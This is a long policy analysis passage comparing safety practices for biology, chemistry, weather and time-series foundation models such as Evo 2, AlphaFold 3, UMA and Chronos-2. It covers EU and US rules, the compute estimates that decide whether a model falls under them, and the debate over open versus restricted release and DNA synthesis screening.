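The Commission lists weather modelling among its examples of what falls outside the rules. A model trained specifically on "weather patterns or physical systems" is excluded even if its training uses 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold, because it generates no language and does a narrow set of tasks. This clearly excludes Aurora and AIFS, and probably UMA, since a set of atoms is also a physical system. The other examples include chess programs and image sharpeners, but no models of DNA, proteins or time series.

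ether0, FutureHouse's chemistry model, answers questions in English, so it is closer to the definition than UMA is, although its range of tasks may be too narrow. A stronger candidate is GPT-Rosalind, a language model for biology and drug discovery. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, OpenAI released it in April 2026 to approved users. The EU's model rules therefore reach biology mainly through language models that know biology.

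Developers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The documentation is the nearest legal equivalent of a model card, but developers don't have to publish it. They have to give it to companies that build on the model and, on request, to regulators. Developers who release a model under an open-source licence are exempt from the documentation requirement under certain conditions.

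The Act requires misuse evaluation and red-teaming only at a higher tier, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. Neither tier requires staged release.

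The Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules since 2 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### When a narrow model has a high-risk use

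The Act also regulates AI systems by what people use them for, however general the underlying model is. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. Amazon may have no duties for publishing Chronos-2, but a company that built the model into a safety system for a power grid would have to manage the system's risks, document it and protect it against manipulated inputs. The last duty would cover an attack that none of the time-series developers describe testing for. A shop that used the same model to forecast sales would have none of these duties.

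None of this applies yet. The law firm Cooley reports that the EU published an amending law on 24 July 2026 that extended the deadlines. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

### How much computation Evo 2 took

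Evo 2 is a useful test of these rules because it is one of the largest biology models and its developers published the figures needed for the calculation. The Commission gives a common approximation for training compute $C$:

$$C\approx 6PD$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting roughly two operations per parameter when the model processes a token, and four more when training adjusts the parameters. Evo 2's largest version has 40 billion parameters, and each of its 9.3 trillion DNA letters is one token:

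$$C\approx 6\times(40\times10^{9})\times(9.3\times10^{12})\approx 2.2\times10^{24}$$

The Commission offers this formula for some large Transformer language models. Evo 2 has a different architecture, and the formula omits the extra computation for attention over very long inputs. Even so, the result is within 1 per cent of the 2.25 × 10²⁴ that Brixi and colleagues reported. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent, and Evo 2 would fall below 10²³ only if this estimate were more than 20 times too high.

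Evo 2 therefore easily passes the EU's compute test but fails the language requirement. The Commission singled out language because models can use it to communicate and reason, which doesn't fit DNA, even if a string of A, C, G and T could be called text. Evo 2's generality is a better argument for including it, since it works on genomes from all forms of life and can both score and write sequences. But all of those tasks are within biology, so the EU's rules for general-purpose models probably don't cover it.

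Classifying Evo 2 as a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act would add few obligations. Its open-source licence would probably exempt the developers from the documentation duty, but they would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Evo 2 was trained with less than a quarter of the 10²⁵ operations above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, so the EU would not require the tests that its developers ran voluntarily.

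A model's generality is also a poor measure of its biological danger. NTI's scan reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large foundation models on specific biological tasks. A small model that predicts how one family of viruses escapes antibodies may deserve more scrutiny than Evo 2, but it is less likely to meet the EU's definition because it does only one thing.

### The American rule that named biology

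President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make companies report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming. They didn't need permission to release a model, and the order didn't require them to stop if the test results were bad.

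Evo 2 exceeded the biological threshold about 22 times over. The largest version of ESM3 would also have exceeded it. The same formula gives about 4.5 × 10²³ operations for the 98 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens that EvolutionaryScale advertised, even if the model was trained on each token only once. Both models would have been far below the general threshold.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which, as the law firm Linklaters notes, ended its testing and reporting requirements. The Evo 2 preprint appeared the following month. How long the training took can be estimated from another of the Commission's formulas, with $N$ processors that each have a peak speed $H$ and run at a fraction $U$ of it:

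$$L=\frac{C}{N\,H\,U}=\frac{2.2\times10^{24}}{2{,}048\times(9.89\times10^{14})\times0.5}\approx 2.2\times10^{6}\text{ seconds}$$

That is about 25 days, if the processors ran at half their peak speed, as the Commission assumes in its examples. The team then had to test the model and write the paper, so most of the training almost certainly happened while the order was in force. The reporting duty applied to "companies", which clearly included NVIDIA but perhaps not the non-profit Arc Institute.

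The lower threshold was still crude. A model with one billion parameters would need nearly 17 trillion tokens to reach 10²³ operations, almost twice Evo 2's training data. Most models in Epoch AI's survey are small, so the rule would have missed nearly all of them, including any that specialise in dangerous viruses. The operation count also doesn't reflect whether a developer left those viruses out of the training data. But of the general AI rules, only this one had a test designed for scientific models, and nothing has replaced that test.

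A planned export control on model weights has lapsed too. It was part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. The control would have applied only to unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would not have covered Evo 2, whose weights are published and whose training used fewer operations.

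### The 2026 framework for top models

The main federal measure now is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026. It set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The government and the developer then choose those partners together. This is in effect a staged release with a government test at the first stage. The order expressly rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence.

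The order covers a model based only on its hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency judges using classified tests. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities", so developers can't determine for themselves whether their models are covered. The order doesn't mention biology, chemistry or weather. Evo 2 can't hack computers, so the framework doesn't cover it, however good it becomes at writing genomes.

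The administration settled the details of the voluntary tests in August. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, also describes them as tests of hacking capability. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so it could contain provisions outsiders don't know about.

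Some critics doubt that complying with the order is voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, makes this case. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed them back on 1 July. The government could try the same with a biology developer, though it is too late to withdraw Evo 2, which is already openly available.

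States have gone further than the federal government. The law firm Pillsbury notes that New York and California have passed laws on frontier models. California's law requires developers of the largest models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons. It covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about 45 times as many as were used to train Evo 2. Members of both parties in Congress have drafted a bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

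### Rules for people who make and buy DNA

Someone who designs a dangerous sequence on a computer usually has to get the DNA made. Under synthesis screening rules, suppliers check the order and the customer's identity before shipping the DNA. These rules apply to suppliers and buyers, so the developer of a DNA model has no duties under them.

Nucleic acid synthesis screening began as a voluntary industry practice. Hopkins (2026) describes how US administrations of both parties then adopted it in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. A new federal policy covers only federally funded research, and NTI calls on Congress to close that gap in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

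The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the bill on 29 January and sponsors it with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to NTI's scan, the bill relies on comparing orders with known hazards, which AI-designed sequences may evade, and its prospects in Congress were unclear in the spring.

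Hopkins finds unusually broad support for such a law, including from the industry, but lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Hopkins also expects a US requirement to affect other countries, because foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to keep selling to American customers. The United Kingdom, the EU and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

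*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), makes separate recommendations for general-purpose AI models, biological data, biological AI tools, and DNA synthesis and laboratories. None of the current federal measures above imposes a duty on developers of biological AI tools.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What brings a model or person under it | Evo 2 |
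|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Binding; fines possible since August 2026 | Generality, usually 10²³ operations plus language, images or video | Enough compute, but probably outside |
| EU duties for systemic risk | Binding; fines possible since August 2026 | A general-purpose model, usually above 10²⁵ operations | Outside |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Law passed; duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | The use of the finished system | Depends on the use |
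| US reporting order of 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological sequences | Far above the biological threshold |
| US export control on weights | Rescinded in May 2025 | Unpublished weights above 10²⁶ operations | Outside |
| US framework of 2026 | Voluntary | Hacking ability | Outside |
| California's frontier-model law | Binding | 10²⁶ operations | Outside |
| US screening policy for funded science | Condition of federal funding | Buying synthetic DNA with federal money | Affects some users, not the developers |
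| US screening bill | Not law | Selling synthetic DNA | Would affect suppliers, not the developers |

### What funders and journals ask for

University scientists build most biology models and depend on grants and publications, so a funder or journal could require safety practices without a new law. The federal screening policy works this way, but it covers the DNA that grantees buy, not the models they train. A White House order of November 2025 on AI for science, mentioned in NTI's scan, also requires "uniform and stringent" data-access processes when outside partners join the programme. That requirement could support data controls for biology models, depending on which data the government restricts.

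Journals mostly ask authors for a statement. *Nature*, which published the Evo 2 paper, has life-science authors complete a form that includes questions about whether others could misuse the work. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, requires authors to state on a checklist whether they put safeguards in place before releasing a model with a high risk of misuse. The checklist's examples are language models, image generators and datasets collected from the web. Authors may answer that the question doesn't apply, and the developer of a protein or chemistry model could easily conclude that it doesn't.

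A stricter requirement would need a standard for passing. Experts NTI interviewed complained that the field has produced many evaluations without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. A funder could require a misuse evaluation of every model, but would have no agreed way to tell which scores should delay a release.

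## Why did some practices spread and others not?

Neither biology nor time-series developers are legally required to test for misuse, so the lack of legal duties cannot explain why some biology developers do and time-series developers do not. Language-model developers also adopted most of these practices before any law required them. The revoked US reporting order may have had some effect, since both Evo 2 and the largest ESM3 exceeded its threshold for biological models. But Biohub reported misuse tests of ESMC in May 2026, 16 months after the order ended. Other explanations fit the cases better, though each fails for at least one of the named models.

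### Technical closeness to language models

If safety practices spread with architectures and code, the fields closest to language models would have the most safety practices. Time-series models are the closest. Chronos uses a language model's design almost unchanged, and *This Time is Different* (Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues, 2025) presents the first version of Toto, which has a decoder-only architecture like most chatbots. Biology comes next because of models like Evo 2, although some biology models resemble language models much less. Weather models took the Transformer mostly from computer vision, and UMA, a chemistry model, uses only selected engineering methods from language models.

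| Field, closest first | Limits on the card | Misuse test | Control over who gets the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | Missing for Chronos-2 and TimesFM 3.0 | None described | None beyond licence terms |
| Biology | Uneven; Evo 2's are in its paper | Results for Evo 2; no scores on ESMC's card | Approval for AlphaFold 3's weights; larger ESM3 versions hosted |
| Weather | Detailed for AIFS | None described | Open weights for most models |
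| Chemistry (UMA) | One known bug | None described | Identity form and use policy |

The spread of safety practices does not match how close each field is to language modeling. Time-series models have the least protection against misuse, and the chemistry model UMA has an access gate that the time-series model Chronos-2 lacks. Even a perfect match would have been weak evidence, because a random ordering of the four fields would match one time in 24.

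The shared-tools explanation does not easily account for time-series developers, because they had ample opportunity to learn the practices. Amazon, Google and Salesforce build both language models and forecasting models, so their forecasting teams had colleagues who knew about red-teaming and misuse evaluations.

Whether a model works in words predicts whether these safety practices are applied to it better than its architecture does. FutureHouse trained ether0, which takes questions in English, to refuse some requests. NTI reports that OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, its language model for biology, through a trusted-access programme. But OpenAI also helped establish these practices, so GPT-Rosalind's restrictions may be due as much to its developer as to its use of language.

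Some safety practices did not spread because they don't fit other kinds of models. UMA cannot refuse a request, and a weather forecast has no harmful content to filter. But any model can have a card that lists its weaknesses, so poor fit does not explain why Amazon left them off the Chronos-2 card.

### Practices that come with the platform

A few practices did spread with the tools, mainly those that a hosting platform carries out or starts for the developer. Hugging Face automatically scans uploaded files, gives every developer a blank model card and offers gated access. In *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2024) describe how developers can make users log in, give contact details and accept a licence. But developers have to turn on gated access themselves, and it may put users off. Carter and colleagues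 also note that model cards are neither required nor standardised.

Practices seem to spread more easily when they take less work. A developer can post a model card with fields left blank, as Salesforce did for Moirai-MoE, or copy a use policy from another product. Evaluating a protein model for misuse takes more work because it requires biologists who can recognise a dangerous result, a way to score it and a plan for keeping the details private.

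Nearly all of the popular open-weight models that Chae and colleagues examined had a model card, but only about a fifth came with a use policy. This finding and the rarity of safeguards among biology models both fit this idea. However, most of the developers that Chae and colleagues discuss make language models, and Epoch AI did not count model cards, so the evidence from the scientific fields comes mostly from individual models.

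Developers also lacked ready-made tests. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) told the US government that existing methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities focused largely on frontier language models, and that very few public methods existed for biological models. The Center cited ESM3 as a promising example. Its developers saved work by turning an existing performance benchmark into a safety evaluation, although neither the launch post nor the open model's card gives a result.

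Evo 2 does not fit the pattern. Its developers did the laborious work of testing for viral abilities but left out the identity form, which is easy to set up, because they wanted the model to be fully open. Whether a team adopts a practice therefore depends on more than the effort it takes, since a team committed to open science may object on principle to restricting access.

### The same company in different fields

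Comparing models from one company helps to separate the influence of the field from that of company policy.

Google's models fit the idea that developers respond to perceived hazard, since the company gave most attention to biology, the field that people most associate with catastrophic harm. For AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind consulted dozens of specialists, wrote a risk assessment and put a filter on its server. For WeatherNext, Google describes technical faults but does not discuss deliberate misuse. The TimesFM 3.0 model card lists no limits. But TimesFM came from Google Research and AlphaFold 3 from Google DeepMind, so the habits of the two divisions may also have mattered.

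Meta used almost the same policy for models in different fields. It reused its language-model policy for UMA without naming the chemical weapons law, and it used the same template for its *Seamless Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers its speech-translation models.

Other researchers working on similar models saw no need for a gate. *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026) states that atomistic foundation models for materials simulation "pose no high risk for misuse" and need nothing beyond standard open-source release. Meta's gate therefore seems to reflect company policy more than a shared view among chemists.

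NVIDIA also uses the same text in different fields. On the card for one of its weather models, NVIDIA tells developers to check that the model suits their industry and "addresses unforeseen product misuse". In an edit called "Add ethical considerations", an employee added the same standard paragraph to the end of the card for an NVIDIA language and image model, below the licence.

NVIDIA's forms show where this approach fails. In the bias section for FourCastNet 3, NVIDIA has to name the characteristic with the greatest difference in performance, and it answers "N/A". But weather models perform better in some places than in others, which is why ECMWF reports results for AIFS by region. The person who filled in the form may have thought only of differences between groups of people, since another question in the section is about "protected classes".

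Another NVIDIA weather card has much better answers. The explainability form for *healda*, a model that estimates the current state of the atmosphere, names weather and climate researchers as the intended users and lists dozens of output variables. Engineers would know these facts without running a new test. Two forms are weak evidence, but they suggest that a company can get useful answers from a general form when its engineers already know them.

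NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* says the company stores all relevant data from its risk evaluations in model cards, but the safety section of FourCastNet 3's card has only short, general answers. NVIDIA may have decided that a weather model needed no fuller evaluation, which would be reasonable, but the card doesn't record such a decision.

In biology, NVIDIA helped build Evo 2, which underwent far more misuse testing than any of these weather models. But Brixi and colleagues credit the collaboration on risk to experts who had raised concerns about the first Evo, so Evo 2 is weak evidence that NVIDIA's own policy led to the tests.

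Across the three companies, the wording of policies and forms depended mostly on the company. The decision to examine misuse depended more on the field, though the evidence for this comes largely from AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2.

### Why organisations copy each other

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that make organisations in the same field grow alike, even when this doesn't make them work better. The first is coercion, which comes from laws and from other organisations they depend on. The second is imitation, since people who are unsure what works often copy somebody who appears successful. The third is professional norms, which spread when people with similar training move between employers and bring the same idea of good practice.

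Use policies seem to have spread by imitation. One reason to think so is that they lost a function when developers copied them. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that many language-model developers say they use training from human feedback to make their models less likely to produce what the policy forbids. For Llama 2, the risks Meta wanted this training to reduce matched the categories in its use policy. UMA has a use policy but no equivalent training, so the policy doesn't shape the model's behavior.

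DiMaggio and Powell were explaining why different organisations become similar, so their theory doesn't strictly apply to Meta copying itself. A legal department that prefers wording it has already approved would produce the same result.

Policies from biology organisations are closer to what the theory describes. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of the start-up Chai Discovery, dated September 2024, lists prohibited uses of its Chai-1 model. The policy also covers the model's outputs and anything derived from them, whether people download the model or use the web portal. Chai may have copied a familiar form, or it may have wanted legal protection, and the policy alone does not show which.

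An organisation can also adapt a form it copies. Biohub forbids users from combining a model's outputs with other tools for prohibited purposes. That rule suits protein models, which researchers often use as one step in a longer design process.

Professional norms better explain the tests in biology. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that biologists have worked for decades to reduce the risks of research that could help or harm the public. They wanted developers to use that experience when deciding which AI capabilities to test. Two of these researchers had also signed the voluntary commitments on protein design, which include evaluating models before release.

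Pannu and colleagues also criticised an early safeguard in the first Evo model. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data, but within weeks other scientists fine-tuned the model on such viruses. Pannu later went from criticising models to helping build Evo 2 and ESMC, which is some of the clearest evidence that people can carry a practice into a project. In this case the practice came at least partly from biosecurity, which has its own tradition of assessing dangerous research.

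The Frontier Model Forum says frontier developers have committed to researching, testing and sharing safeguards against biological misuse. This commitment also gives staff at language-model companies a reason to keep working on the problem, even if no law requires a particular test.

Professional norms can also work against restrictions. Carter and colleagues report that when *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without requiring the source code, researchers criticised both the journal and Google DeepMind. After these complaints, the company promised to release more, including the weights. Many protein designers saw openness as part of good science, and their pressure helped loosen one of the field's stricter access controls.

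Professional norms help explain both the tests of Evo 2 and the wider release of AlphaFold 3. They are less useful for predicting what a developer will do, because that requires knowing in advance which norm matters more to its staff.

### What developers say about their reasons

Carter and colleagues interviewed more than 20 people with expertise in biological design tools, biosecurity and related subjects, then discussed the findings at a workshop. Participants repeatedly expressed uncertainty about what the tools could do if misused and how easily someone could turn a design into a physical danger. Carter and colleagues also found that many developers and users were unaware of possible biosecurity risks.

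Some obstacles are practical. A developer who wants to admit only legitimate users has little guidance on who qualifies. Hosting a tool takes computing power and web development skills, which academic teams often lack. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) warns that cloud hosting can be too expensive for smaller non-commercial developers.

University grants rarely pay to maintain a finished project, which makes it harder for a laboratory to keep its model behind a server that it must go on paying for. If it releases the weights instead, it can be more confident that people will still have the model after its staff leave. Funders and publishers often favour open sharing too. Pannu and colleagues also cite the pressure on academics to publish and the difficulty of designing safety measures when these are "neither standardized nor broadly followed".

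These problems help to explain why biology models have so few safeguards, since Epoch AI found that universities produce the vast majority of these models. But the problems explain missing access controls better than missing tests or empty model cards, and they do not apply to Amazon, which can afford both servers and safety staff. The non-profit Arc Institute reported more informative misuse tests than any of the companies did for their biology models.

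Universities may not value openness more than companies do. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, found no significant difference between those in academia and those in industry in how important they thought it was to share various aspects of research. The survey predates ChatGPT and measured opinions, so the two groups may still behave differently. Carter and colleagues also heard from researchers who prefer to keep tools closed, either to sell them later or to finish laboratory experiments before competitors can use the tools.

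Academic hosting can attract users when it makes a tool more convenient. People use PathogenWatch and Microreact, two open-source tools for analysing and displaying genomic data, almost entirely through the developers' websites. Carter and colleagues say people like that they don't need to program and can store and share their results. A safeguard on such a site would reach most users even though the code is public.

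Experts' concern about misuse does not necessarily change what developers do. Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues interviewed 130 experts from universities, government, industry and policy for *Generative AI for Biosciences* (2025). About 76 per cent were concerned about the misuse of AI in biology, and 74 per cent wanted new forms of governance. This is compatible with the low awareness that Carter and colleagues found, because not all the interviewees were model developers.

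Several developers explained in their NeurIPS checklists why they answered that the question about safeguards did not apply. Their answers don't establish how common that conclusion is.

Many papers compare their models with the form's examples, such as language models and image generators. *OliO* (2026) describes its forecasting tool as low-risk "compared to large-scale generative models". *Tyche* (2026), which presents a weather model, gives "generation of deceptive content" as an example of misuse. *Multi-Quantile Regression for Extreme Precipitation Downscaling* (2026) rules out risks "of the kind contemplated by this question" because its rainfall model generates neither language nor images.

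Their conclusion is probably right for all three models, but the comparison with chatbots could mislead the developer of a model with different dangers. *Bidirectional Representations Augmented Autoregressive Biological Sequence Generation* (2025) also argues from the model's category, stating that a model for peptide sequencing falls outside the high-risk types described in the guidelines. A better reason would be that the model identifies existing peptides and does not help anyone design a harmful one.

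*Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) comes closer to giving such a reason. It says that its model analyses gene activity in cells and does not design biological sequences. Designing sequences is an ability that matters for biosecurity, and another biologist could check whether the model has it.

*Structure-aware Reinforcement Learning for Protein Directed Evolution* (2026) gives a less convincing answer. It states that the work releases no high-risk generative model, and that people must test and inspect the proposed proteins before using them. Laboratory tests can show whether a protein works, but a malicious user would want to know that too, so the tests would not stop them. Inspection protects the public only if someone other than that user does it.

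The NeurIPS checklist is mildly coercive, since researchers need publications and must fill it in. It gets them to write about safeguards, but they can satisfy it with one sentence. In *Mesh Interpolation Graph Network for Dynamic and Spatially Irregular Global Weather Forecasting* (2025), the whole justification is "This paper poses no safety risks."

### Older checks and new documents

A field's existing quality checks also affect which language-model practices it adopts. Weather forecasters already compared their forecasts with observations, so ECMWF had plenty of results to report on the AIFS model card. Chemists already measured errors against practical targets, and Meta's team did the same for UMA. Both developers could report safety-relevant limits without inventing a new kind of test.

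ECMWF ran the older checks and also wrote a detailed model card, which suggests that the older checks did not simply replace the new practices. The results of those checks made the card better, but the checks do not test for manipulated data.

Developers can have results and still not put them on the model card. Amazon left Chronos-2's published river-flow scores off its card, although adding them would have required neither a biosecurity expert nor a new experiment. Most likely, nobody was responsible for adding them, or the team wrote the card mainly to help people install the model.

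### Causes that are hard to separate

Several differences between biology and time series could help explain why biology has more misuse tests. Biology models have more obvious harmful uses, and biosecurity specialists were already studying such risks. Philanthropists also fund work on the problem. Sentinel Bio, for example, funded both Epoch's survey and the report by Carter and colleagues. Four fields are too few to show how much each difference matters.

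Companies are also hard to compare because those with detailed safety policies tend to have more money, more lawyers and greater public scrutiny. Some developers may have run misuse tests and never published them.

Epoch's unpublished safeguard records could help separate the effect of a model's hazard from the effect of its developer's resources on whether it has safeguards. Researchers could compare university and company models that predict the properties of pathogens, since these have similar potential for misuse. But many of the groups compared would contain one safeguarded model or none, because only about 17 models outside the frontier language models have any safeguard and Epoch has information on institutions and countries for only about 72 per cent of all models.

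Interviews with the developers of Chronos-2, TimesFM and AIFS, using the questions that Carter and colleagues asked about biological tools, could show whether those teams considered misuse and dismissed it or never discussed it.

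## Should these fields adopt language-model practices or rely on other protections?

A missing safety practice matters only if it would protect someone, and researchers disagree about when it would. Most of the debate concerns biology, where misuse could do the most damage. Some researchers want to restrict access to the most capable biology models, while others want to keep models open. Others would test only for the worst dangers, and still others would place controls elsewhere, such as on the sale of synthetic DNA.

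### Who needs a protein-design model?

*Position*, a paper at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, argues for restricted release. Companies build chatbots for everyone, but only a small community of researchers has a legitimate need for an advanced protein-design model. The general public therefore loses little if access is restricted, whereas open release reduces the expertise and resources needed to engineer a hazardous protein. The paper proposes reserving high-risk models for trusted researchers and institutions and keeping lower-risk work open. If this is right, restricted access suits biology models better than the chatbots for which developers first used it.

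Carter and Butchello have worked out in some detail how restriction could operate. Their framework relaxes the requirements by one level if the developer hosts the model instead of handing it over:

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
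| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, not validated in the laboratory | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a virus used in gene therapy | The same users, if they have a reason | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | The same users, if they have a specific project | The same users, if they have a reason |

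At level 2, a developer would check an applicant's email address and affiliation. At level 3, it might also call the applicant or look up their publications. At level 4, it would ask for evidence of the project, such as a grant.

When its preprint appeared, Evo 2 resembled Carter and Butchello's example of a level 2 model. At that level, the Arc Institute would have had to ask people who downloaded it for little more than Meta asks of UMA's users. Carter and Butchello treat laboratory validation of new designs as a reason to consider a higher level. But by the time tests showed that some bacteriophages designed with Evo 2 worked, the institute could no longer tighten access because the weights were already public. Developers therefore have to allow for abilities that haven't yet been demonstrated before they release weights.

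The claim that few people need these models is questionable. Evo 2 has been downloaded from Hugging Face roughly 100,000 times, and even if automated systems made many of those downloads, the Arc Institute could hardly have listed the legitimate users in advance. Supporters of restriction can answer that they would restrict only high-risk models, and that Evo 2 may not be one because it was trained without data on human viruses.

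### What do scientists lose when a model is closed?

Scientists argued for openness in May 2024, after *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the model's code. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues told the journal's editors that researchers had extended AlphaFold 2 to protein design and other new uses because they could download it. With AlphaFold 3, researchers could make only ten predictions a day on Google DeepMind's server. The server also refused new drug-like molecules, so nobody outside the company could check one of the paper's central claims.

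One of the ten authors, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and asked repeatedly for the code without getting it. Other teams would have needed months to turn the published outline of the program into working software. The letter also argued that universities increasingly can't afford to train such models, so if companies keep theirs closed, much of the research will happen only inside companies.

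More than 500 people had signed the open letter about AlphaFold3 before Google DeepMind promised to release the model's weights to academics. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, puts the total above 1,000 by 28 May. Defensive research is another reason to give scientists access. Carter and Butchello note that the tools that help vaccine designers understand a new virus are often the ones that cause concern, and that scientists need full access to some of them to check and improve them.

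The letter never mentions misuse, however, and a developer could address most of its complaints without releasing the weights to everyone. The developer could share the code with reviewers in confidence and let server users run more predictions and submit new molecules. Google DeepMind eventually made a similar compromise by giving approved academics access to the weights.

Carter and Butchello also argue that open weights aren't always best for poorer laboratories. A laboratory without powerful processors or a programmer may get more from a hosted model than from weights it can't run. They suggest that funders pay for hosting if developers manage access responsibly. Hosting helps laboratories that want predictions more than those that want to examine the model's internals or build on it. Some hosted services let users fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, which meets part of that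 need.

### A scalpel or an axe

Pannu and colleagues argue that nobody could test every model for every conceivable misuse, and that trying would sacrifice too much knowledge and preparation for epidemics. They recommend that testers use "a scalpel rather than an ax" and look for abilities that could make it possible, faster or easier to create something capable of causing a pandemic, or an equivalent disaster among animals or plants. Supporters of both openness and restriction could accept this position.

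They would test models for dangerous abilities instead of checking them against a list of dangerous organisms. A list is easy to apply, but it can't include an organism that doesn't exist yet, and it may make people less watchful for new dangers. They also want developers to decide in advance which test results would be too dangerous and how they would respond. If most biology models turned out to lack the dangerous abilities, developers could release those models with more confidence.

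When Pannu and colleagues examined 12 language-model developers in March 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published thresholds for biological risk. The proposal therefore asked biology developers to adopt a practice that most language-model developers had not publicly adopted.

Under this standard, weather and time-series models would need no misuse evaluation. Most chemistry models would also be exempt, because a poison doesn't spread from person to person as a virus does. That seems too lenient for ether0, which designs drug-like molecules, so chemists would need their own definition of severe harm.

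Someone still has to decide which models to test, and many academic developers lack the expertise to do so. To help them, Carter and Butchello list misuse scenarios for eight kinds of biological tool. A developer can review the relevant scenarios before training begins, when the data and the release plan are still easy to change.

The Partnership on AI develops guidance with companies, universities and civil-society groups. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* sets lighter expectations for "specialized narrow purpose" models, such as music generators. It places "scientific models" one tier higher, alongside chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, where the minimum practices include red-teaming by independent experts. It tells developers who are unsure which tier applies to choose the higher one.

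Read literally, this would require Microsoft to hire outside red-teamers for Aurora as if it were a chatbot. The tier's description is more limited than its list of examples, since it covers only "some" narrow models in scientific, biological or other high-consequence fields. Aurora could arguably count, because people make life-and-death decisions using forecasts. But a scientific subject is a poor measure of hazard, since sorting by subject would put a model that classifies galaxies in the same tier as one that designs proteins.

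Chronos-2 fits the lighter tier better. Developers in that tier are still expected to look for new risks with techniques such as red-teaming, and to publish the model's intended uses, limitations and test results. If effort were scaled to hazard, Amazon would not need to do a biosecurity review, but it would still need to add the missing limitations to the model card.

### Controls on DNA and data

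A safeguard outside the model works no matter which model someone uses. In June 2026, life scientists, technologists, national-security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening of DNA orders in an *Open Letter* (2026) published by the biotechnology magazine GEN. The signatories consider screening one of the most effective and least restrictive measures available, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. A supplier can stop a dangerous order even if the design came from a downloaded model with no safeguards, and researchers can still use any model.

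US law does not yet require all suppliers to carry out such screening. Pannu and colleagues consider screening essential but insufficient, because once a dangerous design is public, people in places without screening can use it too. The Frontier Model Forum adds that suppliers will have to keep updating their software to recognise sequences that AI has reformulated.

Bloomfield and colleagues would put controls on data, mainly new, unpublished data. Their lowest restricted level covers data from which a model could learn the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi. The highest covers data on changes that make a potential pandemic virus more harmful. For the most sensitive data, they propose secure computing centres like those that already hold medical records. Approved researchers would submit programs to run there, and only checked results could leave. Nobody could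 remove the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data.

Restricting this data could make open release safer, because developers have less reason to withhold a model if nobody can easily get the data needed to give it a dangerous ability. The proposal restricts a small amount of data so that most models can stay open, which makes it more attractive to supporters of open science than restricting the models themselves.

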